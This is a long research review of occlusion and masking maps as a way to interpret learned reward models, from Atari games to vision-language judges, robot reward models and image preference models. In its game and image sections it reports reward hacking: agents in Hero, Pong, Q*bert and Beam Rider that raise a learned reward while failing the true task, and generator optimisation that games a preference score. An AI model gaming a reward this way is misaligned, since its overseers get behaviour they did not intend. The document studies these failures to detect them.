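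The subtraction assumes that the square does equal harm in both places and that the sky adds nothing to the reward, but neither is certain. A grey square stands out more against smooth sky than against a busy background, so 0.6 may be too much to subtract. But people may find damage to a face especially unpleasant, so part of the 0.3 may still be due to the square.

Covering several control regions with the same square shows how much the square itself affects the reward. If it lowers the reward by 0.9 on the face, 0.6 on the sky, 0.4 on a wall and 0.7 on grass, the face accounts for between 0.2 and 0.5 of its drop. A region whose drop falls within the range of the controls, such as a hand at 0.65, shouldn't be considered important based on that map alone.

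## What did occlusion maps show about rewards learned for games?

The earliest occlusion maps of learned rewards appear to come from Atari games. Brown and colleagues mapped rewards for eight games in 2019, and the bright regions were mostly things a player would care about, such as enemies and balls. Michaud and colleagues mapped two games in 2020 and found that one of their rewards depended mainly on the score display. Both groups also trained agents on these rewards, and a sensible map was a poor predictor of whether an agent would play well.

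### Eight games, twelve recordings each

Brown and colleagues called their method T-REX. For each game, they trained an agent on the true score, saved copies of it during training, and used them to record 12 full games of varying quality. The reward model received only the ranking of the recordings, not their scores. For every game except Enduro, it learned from 6,000 pairs of clips, and the clip from the better recording never began earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. The researchers point out that this encourages rewards that rise as a game progresses.

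Before training, the researchers hid the score and the number of lives so that the network couldn't simply learn to recognize, for example, how many digits the score had. They also hid other displays, such as the number of enemy ships left in Beam Rider, the power level in Hero and the race position in Enduro. In Seaquest, this removed useful information. With the oxygen meter hidden, the reward model couldn't directly detect low air, even though running out of air is one of the worst outcomes in that game.

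They made the maps with the 3-pixel patch and summed absolute changes described earlier, filling the patch with the game's background color. For each game, they mapped the observation (a stack of four frames) with the highest reward in a set of recordings and the one with the lowest.

In Beam Rider, a space shooter, the observation with the highest reward shows the player destroying an enemy ship. Its occlusion map is bright at the approaching enemies and at the shot that destroyed the ship. The observation with the lowest reward shows an enemy shot destroying the player's ship. In its map, the enemies are brightest, followed by the incoming shot. In Pong, the ball is brightest and the paddles are fainter.

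The results for Space Invaders are more surprising. The observation with the highest reward shows a screen cleared of aliens with the player's protective barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the screen. Its map is bright at the barriers but not at the player's ship, even though the ship's position matters a great deal when aliens are shooting at it. The observation with the lowest reward shows the start of a game, and its map is brightest at the aliens and barriers closest to the ship.

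The table compares the maps with two other results. The third column shows how well the reward model's totals matched the true scores on a wider range of recordings, including some much better than the 12 demonstrations. The last column gives the agent's average true score in the best of three training runs.

| Game | Bright regions | Match with true scores | Best demonstration | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
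| Beam Rider | Enemy ships, shots | Good | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | Bricks, some ball and paddle | Good | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | Cars, sides of the road, odometer | Good | 84 | 586.8 |
| Hero | Character, explosion, walls | Weaker | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | Ball, some paddles | Weaker | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | Stairs | Weaker | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | Nearby enemies, submarine | Good | 600 | 747.3 |
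| Space Invaders | Aliens, barriers | Good | 600 | 1,032.5 |

Brown and colleagues concluded that the maps suggest "our networks are learning relevant features of the reward function". Two observations per game are weak evidence for that, especially as they are the most extreme ones. The choice of fill also makes some of the maps look better than they are. Most of the screen in Pong is empty, and painting over it in the background color changes nothing, so the reward can't change there. Even an untrained network would give a map with bright spots around the few objects on the screen. The Pong map could therefore hardly have highlighted anything irrelevant, though it does show that the ball mattered more than the paddles.

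The Enduro maps are more useful. Enduro is a racing game scored by the number of cars the player passes. The researchers had hidden the bottom half of the dashboard, but the odometer still shows up on the map. It could be a spurious cue, because it rises as the race goes on whether or not the player passes anyone. Researchers who hide displays in advance can miss one, and an occlusion map can reveal it.

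### Good maps and bad play

In Hero, the player moves through a maze, blows up walls, rescues people and destroys enemies. The observation with the lowest reward shows a bomb killing the player's character and leaving the wall intact. The map is bright at the character, the explosion and the wall. This looks sensible, but the agent trained on this reward scored 0, while the demonstrations averaged 6,742 and the best reached 13,235. When people ranked the recordings instead, the agent scored 2.5.

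Brown and colleagues blame the game's complexity and poor extrapolation, meaning the reward model probably gave wrong rewards in situations unlike its training recordings. An occlusion map can't test this because it only shows what the reward depends on in one image. The map also shows only the absolute size of each change, so the explosion could even have raised the reward.

An earlier experiment suggests how such a failure can happen. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) describes freezing reward models that had already trained successful agents and using them to train new agents from scratch.

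In Hero and two other games, the new agents learned to raise the predicted reward while the true score collapsed. The problem did not persist when new feedback kept arriving during training. T-REX also trains its agents on a frozen reward, so the same thing may have happened in its version of Hero.

The comparison with true scores flagged Hero, along with Pong and Q\*bert. But it was not reliable either, because the Q\*bert agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration. It did so by repeatedly luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. The Q\*bert map did not help predict this. It was bright at the stairs, and the researchers could not interpret the pattern.

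In Pong, the agent beat the best demonstration but still lost on average. Brown and colleagues found that its learned reward favored long games without a clear winner. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar result in 2017, when they trained a Pong reward only on comparisons from the start of training. Their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. Rewards for long volleys and for winning both depend on the ball and the paddles, so they could produce the same occlusion map.

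In a second paper from the same group, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed the need for a ranking. They trained a network to imitate the demonstrations, made it act more and more randomly, and assumed that more randomness meant worse play. They then made occlusion maps for seven games with the same 3-by-3 patch. The Pong map was bright at the ball and paddles, and at some artifacts outside the playing field. The agent trained on the learned Pong reward scored −9.5 on average, compared with 3.7 for the demonstrations.

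They also trained agents on a constant reward of 1 per time step. The occlusion map of a constant reward is blank, since nothing on the screen can change it. In Pong, the agent trained on the constant reward scored −5.3, better than the one trained on the learned reward. In Seaquest and Enduro, the constant reward led to scores of 1 and 0, against 801 and 247.9 for the learned rewards. The researchers cite the maps as further evidence that their learned rewards did more than encourage the agent to stay alive. That is a fair reading of the maps, although the extra detail in the learned reward made the agent worse in Pong.

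### The score display in Seaquest

The T-REX maps came out in an appendix the year before Michaud and colleagues' NeurIPS workshop paper, which they believed was the first to interpret a reward network. They cite T-REX as a method for learning rewards but don't mention its maps, so they probably overlooked them. Their contribution was to use maps to form hypotheses, which they then tested by changing the game or building inputs by hand.

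They trained their reward models on games played by an expert agent, using regression on the true reward, which was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. This is easier than learning from people's choices because the labels contain no mistakes, so any fault in the learned rewards is hard to blame on bad data.

The input was a stack of the four latest greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels. The researchers made the occlusion maps with the blur that Greydanus and colleagues developed for game-playing agents, using a width of 3 pixels. They say the blur removes information about exactly where something is and, in a stack of frames, how it moves. They also tried integrated gradients, Shapley values and two other methods, which worked poorly.

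In Breakout, the region around the ball was usually the brightest. That makes sense for a reward that detects the moment of scoring, since a point is probably coming if the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them, but not if it is far away.

The T-REX map of Breakout was brightest at the bricks instead. Both maps can be right, because the two rewards were trained differently. Michaud and colleagues' model had to identify the exact step on which the player scored, while the T-REX model only had to give better recordings a higher total, which counting missing bricks does well. Kalra and Brown (2023) found support for this explanation in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, where they trained a small decision tree as the reward model on the T-REX recordings. The tree sends each observation left or right at a few branching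 points until it reaches a reward. It rewarded missing bricks, and they found no evidence that it recognized the ball hitting one.

If the T-REX reward worked the same way, painting over bricks would have raised it, but the published map can't confirm this because it doesn't show whether covering a region raised or lowered the reward.

In Seaquest, the score display was most consistently the brightest region. The displayed score changes on the same time step as the reward, so the model could predict the reward by detecting a change in those pixels, without interpreting the digits or anything else in the game. Breakout also displays a score, but it changes one step after the reward, too late to help predict it.

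Michaud and colleagues then removed the score from both games without retraining the reward models. The Breakout rewards stayed the same, with 0s and 1s at the right times, but the Seaquest rewards became much noisier. Both results fit the maps. The Seaquest result is the clearest success of occlusion in this literature because the map pointed to a spurious cue and a separate test confirmed that the reward depended on it.

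They next trained new agents for 10 million time steps, with the score either shown or removed. All the learned rewards came from models trained with the score on display. The table gives each agent's return, which is the total true reward it collected:

| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
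| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

The learned Seaquest reward relied mainly on the on-screen score. With the score removed, an agent trained on the learned reward still reached 540, compared with 934 for an agent trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that a reward can change a great deal and still train a reasonable agent.

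Removing the score lowered the Seaquest return by 24% with the learned reward and by 47% with the true reward, which doesn't depend on the displayed score. In Breakout, the return fell by 37% even though the learned reward hadn't changed. Some of these drops must therefore come from the agents, which also had to play without seeing the score, or from chance differences between training runs. The table doesn't report how much the runs varied, so it can't show how much of the Seaquest drop was due to the damaged reward.

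Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score display when testing reward learning on Atari games. Christiano and colleagues had already blacked out the score in all seven of their games in 2017, because a model could in theory use it to infer the reward. They also covered the enemy count in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) describes the same precaution for scores and lives. The Seaquest map added evidence that a model can use the score this way in practice.

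The precaution is still easy to miss. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes a software suite for testing reward learning that aims to remove such giveaways, including the score. But most of the suite's Atari games still show the score, according to its PyPI download page, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*.

### A reward for not seeing the goal

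Michaud and colleagues' most detailed case is a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal block, which a coin flip places in the top left or bottom right corner. They used gradients here instead of occluding regions by blurring them, because each image is only 11 by 11 pixels and a single pixel can matter.

The reward model takes an image from before a move and one from after it. The true reward is 1 if the agent moves onto a square where a goal was visible before the move. Computing this requires both images, but the gradients were far larger for the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model had learned a different rule, which gives 1 if no goal is visible after the move and 0 otherwise. The two rules always agree in this game because the agent hides the only goal by standing on it.

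They tested the guess with images that could never occur in the game:

| Image after the move | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent on one of two goals | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent on a goal, many others visible | 1 | Negative |

The last result suggests that the model subtracts something for each visible goal, which differs slightly from the yes-or-no rule they had guessed.

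Removing the goal amounts to an occlusion test with the background as the fill. The learned reward is about 0 with the goal in view and about 1 without it, so the signed change (original minus occluded) is about −1. A signed map would have revealed the error by showing that the goal lowers the reward. An absolute map would have hidden it, because it would have shown only a bright block at the goal, as one would hope to see for a correct reward.

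Michaud and colleagues then made a version of the game called TwoGoals, with a goal in both corners. The learned reward was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, instead of the true values of 1 and 0. Even so, in both versions of the game, agents trained on the learned reward did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one. Reaching a goal still gave a higher reward than anything else the agent could do.

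This was partly luck. Michaud and colleagues describe another version, which they did not build, with an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent following the learned reward would go straight to that object and get a true return of 0.

### What came after

Later researchers have mostly used other tools to explain game rewards. Kalra and Brown, one of whom had led the work on T-REX, say the earlier Atari heatmaps had mixed results. For their own Atari rewards, which were decision trees, they sorted observations by how strongly each branching point sent them left, then examined the observations at both extremes.

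In Beam Rider, this revealed that one branching point gave a high reward to observations where the player seemed about to hit an enemy, but a reward of 0 to those where the player had just hit one. The screen flashes yellow when the player loses a life, and a yellow flash also appears when the player destroys an enemy. The model had apparently learned to treat every flash as a lost life. A small patch is badly suited to finding such a cue because it covers only 9 of a frame's 7,056 pixels, while the flash fills the screen.

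Agents trained on these trees moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired. Agents that Kalra and Brown trained on T-REX rewards did the same, although the 2019 maps of Beam Rider were bright at enemies and shots. These agents averaged 323 points, about a tenth of the 2019 result, but the scores aren't comparable because Kalra and Brown used a different training algorithm and a shorter run.

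They did use a kind of occlusion map on a simpler game, in which an agent moves between squares showing handwritten digits and receives each digit's value as its reward. Starting from a blank image, they switched single pixels on and off and recorded how each branching point in the reward model's tree responded. With the digits 0 to 3, the maps clearly showed strokes that separate one digit from another, such as the vertical line of a 1. With all ten digits and a deeper tree, the model was hard to interpret, even though agents trained on it still earned about 97% of the best possible return.

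Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, responded to the problem that very different rewards can train similar agents. Before visualizing a reward, they convert it into a simpler one with the same best policy. This worked well on rewards they had designed and then deliberately complicated. Rewards learned from comparisons remained noisy, which they attribute to real errors in what the models had learned. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists this method in its section on interpretable evaluation, along with watching the behavior of a policy trained on the reward, but doesn't list occlusion there.

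Later work has found it useful to check whether a change to the input raises or lowers the reward. Tien and colleagues looked at signed gradients in the task where a simulated arm folded up and spun instead of reaching its target. They found that the reward rose with the difference between the arm's tip and the target along one axis, when it should have fallen. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) applies a similar idea to rewards for robot videos, reporting signed changes after disrupting the order of events instead of hiding regions. The tests repeat, shuffle or partly reverse videos of experts at work, so a good reward should fall. The paper's own reward fell in every test, while a competing reward called VIPER rose when frames were duplicated.

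## What do masking tests show about reward models built on vision-language models?

No published study appears to have computed an occlusion map or a RISE map for a robot reward model, a vision-language model that grades answers, or an image preference model such as PickScore, so the evidence has to come from related tests. Researchers have removed the whole image, switched to a camera that missed the outcome, blacked out regions for models that answer questions, and edited faces. Some models that grade answers needed the image very little. Image preference models do respond to the image, but partly to qualities that masking a small patch can't isolate.

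### Taking away the whole image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that score written answers to questions about an image. They took a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, replaced the layer that outputs text with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on pairs of answers using the Bradley–Terry formula. They did this for three datasets, with and without the images. The table shows how often each model gave the better answer a higher reward, in percent, where guessing gives 50:

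| When the model had the image | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Testing only | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Never | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Removing the image at test time lowered scores by 2.8 points on average. A model that had never received an image did almost as well as one that always received it, so the text of the answers was nearly enough to tell which answer was better.

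POVID shows how this can happen. Its bad answers are good answers with false details inserted, and these details often had nothing to do with the question. A model can therefore learn to give lower scores to answers with irrelevant details, whether or not the details are true. Length explains only a little of the effect. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that the good answer was longer as often as the bad one, text-only accuracy fell slightly but stayed high.

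The shortcut stopped working on new data. The models with images averaged 91.4% on test pairs from their own dataset but 68.1% on pairs from the other two, and the POVID model once scored 47.8%, worse than guessing. To check whether the text was responsible, Li and colleagues split the new pairs by whether a text-only model got them right. The ordinary model was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. A gap this large suggests that the two models relied on much the same cues, though some of those pairs may be harder or mislabeled.

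Selecting answers by reward could also make results worse. The researchers generated 64 answers to each question in the MM-Vet benchmark and kept the one with the highest reward. With the reward model trained on RLHF-V, the selected answers scored 39.9, compared with 43.4 without selection. Giving more weight in training to pairs that a text-only model got wrong raised the selected answers' score to 44.5. It also raised average accuracy on new datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%.

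#### Why the map would be nearly blank

If removing every pixel barely changes the preference margin between two answers in one of these models, covering 2% of them will usually change it even less. An occlusion map of the margin would then be almost blank. It would correctly show that the preference comes from the text, which is a serious fault in a model meant to check answers against an image.

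Li and colleagues measured accuracy, though, which depends only on which answer gets the higher reward. The image may still change the rewards themselves. If it adds 1 to both answers' rewards, a map of either reward could have bright regions while the map of the margin between them stays blank.

A blank map can also have a harmless cause. In the earlier example, the lamp and its reflection each got a value of 0 because either one was enough for the full reward. Removing the whole image distinguishes this case from a model that ignores the image, since the lamp reward falls from 1 to 0 while the image-blind model's reward stays about the same. This test takes one extra run per answer, so it is worth doing before computing a map. The largest change in reward should also appear beside the map, because rescaling the map hides how small the changes are.

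An image preference model such as PickScore can't be image-blind in this way, because it compares two images for the same prompt and only the images differ. It can ignore the prompt, which is a separate problem.

#### Changed verdicts and unchanged ones

*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) criticizes comparisons of accuracy with and without the image. These comparisons need correct labels, and they compare averages, not individual verdicts. If removing the image corrects 10% of a judge's verdicts and makes another 10% wrong, its accuracy stays the same although 20% of its verdicts changed. A judge may also react to the absence of an image rather than the loss of its content, much as a classifier may react to a grey square.

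The paper's test is the closest thing to occlusion for a multimodal judge. It edits the image, leaves the written response alone, and checks whether the verdict changes. For example, if a response mentions a red car, the edit could make the car blue. If the verdict doesn't change, the judge may have disregarded the car or failed to detect the new color. The paper proves that a judge can't do better on this test than on one that puts the error in the response and leaves the image alone, since only the image test requires the judge to detect an edit. An occlusion map would have the same ambiguity, since a small object may get a value near zero because the model never resolved it.

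A judge can also detect a visual detail but fail to use it when scoring. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that multimodal judges often don't penalize responses that contradict the image. Sometimes the judge has misread the image. In other cases it correctly answers a direct question about the same detail, but still scores the false response at least as high as the true one.

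Conversely, a changed verdict doesn't always mean that the judge used the image. In *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), judges graded text with an unrelated image attached, under guidelines to disregard it. The images made the verdicts less stable without adding useful information. Covering part of such an image might also change the verdict, so a map could have bright regions even when the image has no bearing on the answer. Attaching and mapping an unrelated image gives a sense of how large these meaningless changes are.

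### Covering the part that matters

Two studies of question-answering models come closer to ordinary occlusion because they mask only the image region the question is about. Neither tested a reward model, but many reward models start from the same kind of network.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used an object detector to find the relevant region, blurred it, and measured how much the model's probabilities for its next token changed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

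$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ with the original image and $p'(t)$ is its probability with the blurred one. The value is 0 if blurring doesn't change the probabilities. Zhang called a model insensitive to an image if the value was below 0.05. Across six models and three sets of questions, between 40% and 97% of cases fell below this threshold.

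The threshold allows more change than it seems to. If the blur changes a model's probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.8 and of "no" from 0.1 to 0.2, the divergence is only 0.037, and Zhang would count that case as insensitive. A reward based on the log-probability of "yes" would fall by 0.12, which could be enough to reverse a close comparison. The share of blank maps among reward models could therefore be smaller than these figures.

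For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang compared three ways of hiding things on 200 questions:

| What the test altered | Cases below 0.05 | Median divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant region, blurred | 41.5% | 0.09 |
| Relevant region, covered by a patch | 42.0% | 0.09 |
| Whole image, blurred | 6.0% | 2.78 |

Blurring the whole image nearly always changed the output, so the model clearly used the images. Yet in about two out of five cases, the output didn't seem to depend on the region that the question was about. The model may not have used that region, it may have inferred the answer from the surroundings, or the detector may have picked the wrong region. The blur and the patch gave similar totals, but their results may have differed on individual images.

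Zhang also looked for the point where the information got lost. On 83 questions with low sensitivity, a simple classifier used the output of a model's vision encoder to tell whether the image had a blur, and was right 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the model. The model's most likely token changed on only 2% to 11% of these questions. So the encoder's output contained information about the blur, but this had little effect on the language part's output. However, detecting a blur is easier than recognizing the object underneath, so the encoder's output may already have lacked the detail that the question asked for.

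An answer can be right even when masking the image barely affects it. On questions about whether an object is present, Qwen3-VL-8B got 10.5% wrong in the least sensitive fifth of cases and none wrong in the most sensitive fifth. On a benchmark of finer visual details, the pattern was reversed, with 15% wrong in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. A faint map is a reason to look closer at a reward, but it isn't enough to show that the reward is wrong.

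#### A panda that became a television

Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning*, covered regions that annotators had marked as important and compared the models' written reasoning before and after. One advertisement shows a boy on a sofa in a forest, looking at a panda with a laptop. When a black box covered the panda, a model's reasoning described a large black rectangle, identified it as a television, and concluded that the boy was watching it. The mistake was more plausible because the advertisement was for internet and TV services.

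This is missingness bias, which the model's written output makes unusually easy to see. A reward model that outputs only a score would have returned a different number, and the map would have shown the whole change as the effect of losing the panda. If a reward model writes explanations, those for the patches with the largest changes are worth reading. They may reveal that the model mistook the fill for an object. They may also show that the model still describes what is under the patch, in which case a small change in reward doesn't mean that the hidden object is irrelevant to the score.

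The study also covered randomly chosen regions as a control. The table shows how often the final answer changed, in percent:

| Model | Important region covered | Random region covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58.8 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.7 | 58.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 75.7 | 55.4 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 85.7 | 75.5 | 10.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL changed its answers most often when important regions were masked, and Chaturvedi and colleagues call it the model most sensitive to masking. But its answers changed almost as often when the mask covered something unimportant. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answers least often but had the largest difference between the two kinds of mask, so its answers depended most specifically on the important regions. Masking only the important regions would have made Qwen2.5-VL seem the most dependent on them and Gemini the least.

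The absolute rates are hard to interpret. The researchers counted an answer as changed if a text-similarity score fell below 0.90, so rewording alone could count as a change. They counted a response as a hallucination if any step of the reasoning mentioned missing content or introduced something false. With the important region covered, the hallucination rate was 27% for Qwen2.5-VL, 31% for Gemini, 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama. The paper's text describes GPT-4o as the worst, but Llama has the highest rate in its table. Gemini's rate was higher with random masks (53%) than with the important region covered, which would be strange if the measure mainly captured models filling in what they could no longer see. GPT-4o sometimes declined to reason about a covered image and stated its limitations instead, which a reward model that outputs only a number can't do.

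*See like a Robot* (2026) used a better-matched control on a robot policy whose input gives the three-dimensional position of each pixel. It masked the robot and the target object, then placed a mask of the same shape and size over an irrelevant area instead. The policy succeeded in 51.5% of attempts with the moved mask and less often with the original one. The mask's shape can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases.

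### When the camera misses the outcome

Several cameras often film the same robot attempt, so researchers can hide evidence by switching to a worse view instead of painting over pixels. The survey of robot reward models by Liang and colleagues includes such a test. Annotators labeled each camera's view of an attempt as showing enough to judge it, only part of what was needed, or nothing useful. This produced 347 reduced-view videos for which another camera had a clear view of the same attempt.

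The researchers checked whether each model's output rose and fell at the same moments as the robot's actual progress. Their measure, Macro-F1, scores the model on rises and on falls separately and averages the two, so that a model can't do well by always predicting progress. A perfect model gets 1. One that always predicts a rise gets 0.474 on the full benchmark, because nine in ten changes are rises. Here are some of the results:

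| Model | Output | Clear view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|---|
| RynnValue-8B | Seconds until completion | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Percentage complete | 0.466 | 0.337 |
| RoboReward-4B | Grade from 1 to 5 | 0.254 | 0.189 |
| Robometer-4B | Progress | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | Grade from 1 to 5 | 0.551 | 0.511 |
| TOPReward | Log-probability of "True" | 0.434 | 0.427 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | Progress with an explanation | 0.494 | 0.498 |

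The reduced view lowered the score of 24 of the 26 models, which is good evidence that they used what the clear view showed. TOPReward scored below the always-rising baseline even with a clear view, so its score had little room to fall, and its small drop doesn't show that it is robust.

Switching cameras avoids missingness bias, since both views are real footage. But it changes the angle, distance and background as well as the visible evidence, so it can't attribute a drop in reward to any one object. An occlusion map can single out the cup or the gripper, but only with an artificial fill. If the reward drops both when a patch covers the cup and when the cup isn't visible from the other camera, the fill is unlikely to explain the drop.

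#### What a model assumes about the part it can't see

In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing of the task, and the results depended on how the researchers asked about progress. When they showed seven general-purpose models two moments from a video and asked whether the later one was closer to success, six of the models reported progress on 55% to 99% of the changes. The prompt allowed only "closer" or "further", with no option for "unsure". Still, the models could have split their answers evenly, and some reported progress nearly every time. When the researchers instead showed the whole video and asked for a percentage at each moment, the same models gave almost constant numbers and reported a rise on at most 7.2% of changes.

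This difference would also appear in occlusion maps. Suppose a patch hides the cup that a robot has just placed on a saucer. With the first kind of question, a model that tends to report progress may still answer "closer", and the map would not highlight the cup. With the second, the percentage may stop rising, and the map would highlight the cup. The same network and video would produce both maps, so a map needs to be reported with the exact question used.

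In another of the survey's examples, a robot completed its task, but its wrist camera missed the final placement. Most models gave that view a far lower reward than the front view. A low reward can therefore mean either that the task failed or that the camera didn't capture the outcome. Covering the outcome with a patch creates the same ambiguity. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), a reward model for robots that move objects on a table, addresses this by estimating its confidence in each reward, since its predictions get worse when something blocks the scene. A second map, showing how masking each region changes that confidence, could then show which regions the model needs to judge the outcome at all.

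Extra cameras also create redundancy. Five of the models that accept several views did better with a reduced main view and two other cameras than with a single clear view. If the cup appears in three views, covering it in one may not change the reward. The patch has to hide the cup in every view, just as it has to hide a motionless object in every frame of a video. Swapping the main camera also changed the predicted direction more often than running the same input again did.

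Some reward models learn to cope with hidden objects. The training data for *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) includes images with a hand, board, box or cloth inserted in front of the robot's work area. The progress label stays the same because the scene behind the obstacle hasn't changed. This is sensible for a robot that has to work in a cluttered room, but it complicates occlusion maps. The model learns to keep its reward steady when something blocks the view, so a patch over the gripper may have little effect even if the reward normally depends on the gripper. In the survey, two preview versions of the model still lost about 0.06 with reduced views, so the training didn't entirely remove the sensitivity to blocked views.

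### Attractive faces

For image preference models, the main difficulty is that an occlusion map shows which regions of the image affect the reward but not which properties of those regions matter. Covering a face will probably lower the reward, whether the model rewards the presence of a face or its beauty. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, separated these two possibilities by editing faces instead of hiding them.

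They took 100 photographs of celebrities and used a generative model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time. These included age, pale skin and attractiveness, using labels that came with the photographs. With four random strengths per attribute, this gave 16,000 images. They scored each one with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated the correlation between the strength of the edit and the reward:

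| Model | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for CLIP, the image–text model from which many preference models start, which suggests the bias comes from training on people's choices. The researchers found the same tendency in 47 participants, who ranked sets of four faces. Participants were told that all the faces were made by AI, but half were real photographs. Among the real ones, they tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked only about image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked about aesthetic preference.

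A correlation shows how consistently the reward follows the edit but not how far it moves. In one example from the paper, PickScore gave 20.52 to an attractive face from a 2022 image generator and 20.03 to an unattractive one from a 2026 generator, although the older image had visible flaws. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap of 0.49 means a 62% chance that people would prefer the older image. Images from different generators differ in more than attractiveness, so the example illustrates the size of the effect but doesn't measure it.

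Editing has a problem similar to the fill problem in masking, because the generative model may produce cleaner images when it makes a face more attractive. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only one of the five reward models with real photographs in its training data. The correlation with attractiveness was 0.35 in each of two photo collections, which is weaker than with edited faces, but differences in edit quality can't explain it. Captions that described each image in detail usually reduced the correlation with attractiveness, and for ImageReward they eliminated it.

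The bias also affected generated images. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α made faces that a separate classifier rated 0.15 out of 1 for attractiveness on average. After 20 steps of adjusting the generator's starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, the average was 0.87. The reward rose while the images matched the prompt less. An occlusion map would probably have centered on the face both before and after the adjustment, and it would have looked reasonable each time.

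### Brightness, color and composition

Other biases aren't tied to any one part of an image. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used nine reward models to choose training examples for systems that fill in missing parts of images. It found that HPSv2 favors bright light, vivid colors, and complex, detailed compositions, while PickScore tends to favor the opposite. Averaging the rankings of all the models reduced these biases.

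A simple example shows why a patch struggles with such a bias. Suppose a reward is 10 times the average brightness of an image, where black is 0 and white is 1. The sky fills the top half of a picture and has a brightness of 0.9, and the ground has a brightness of 0.3, so the average is 0.6 and the reward is 6. A 35-pixel patch covers 2.4% of a 224-pixel image. The signed change depends on the fill:

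| Fill | Patch on the sky | Patch on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| The image's average brightness | +0.07 | −0.07 |

When the mask is black, the map looks like a faint copy of the picture, brighter in the sky because covering the sky removes more light. When the mask is the average brightness, the sky seems to raise the reward and the ground to lower it. Both maps are correct, but a viewer would probably look for an object in the sky that raises the reward. Neither map shows that brightening the whole picture by 0.1 would raise the reward by 1, giving it a 73% chance of being preferred to the original.

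Composition is even harder to test with masks, because covering an object both removes it and changes the arrangement. If the reward falls, the map can't show which of these was responsible. The better test for all such qualities is to change the whole picture, for example by brightening it, reducing the color, cropping it or moving the subject to one side, and record a single change in reward. That change can then be compared with the reward margins between typical images.

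### Looks and the prompt

Occlusion could still help test whether image preference models check the picture against the prompt. Su and colleagues found that training on people's choices may make models worse at this. On Winoground, a benchmark whose captions describe the same things in different arrangements, HPSv3 gave the correct caption a higher reward 66.9% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Su and colleagues describe as the model HPSv3 started from, scored 83.4%. HPSv3 was about 10 points better at predicting people's preferences. However, Shen and colleagues say that HPSv3 started from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so part of the Winoground gap may come from comparing it with a stronger model.

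Their method of scoring one image with two captions could help separate a patch's effect on how good the image looks from its effect on how well the image matches the caption. The map would show how covering each patch changes the difference between the reward with a correct caption and the reward with an incorrect one. For example, an image of three cups could be scored with one caption that mentions three cups and another that mentions four. If covering a cup lowers both rewards by 1 because the image looks worse, an ordinary map highlights the cup, but the difference between the rewards stays the same. If the difference changes, the model uses that cup to tell the captions apart. Any drop in reward that the fill causes equally under both captions cancels out. No one seems to have tried this on a preference model yet.

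### A gradient map that steers training

*SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns an image reward into a map, though it uses gradients and the map is for training instead of explanation. It builds on Flow-GRPO, which generates several images for a prompt, compares their rewards, and makes the better images more likely and the worse ones less likely. Flow-GRPO treats every part of an image alike, and Yang and colleagues wanted to concentrate the training on the parts that the prompt describes.

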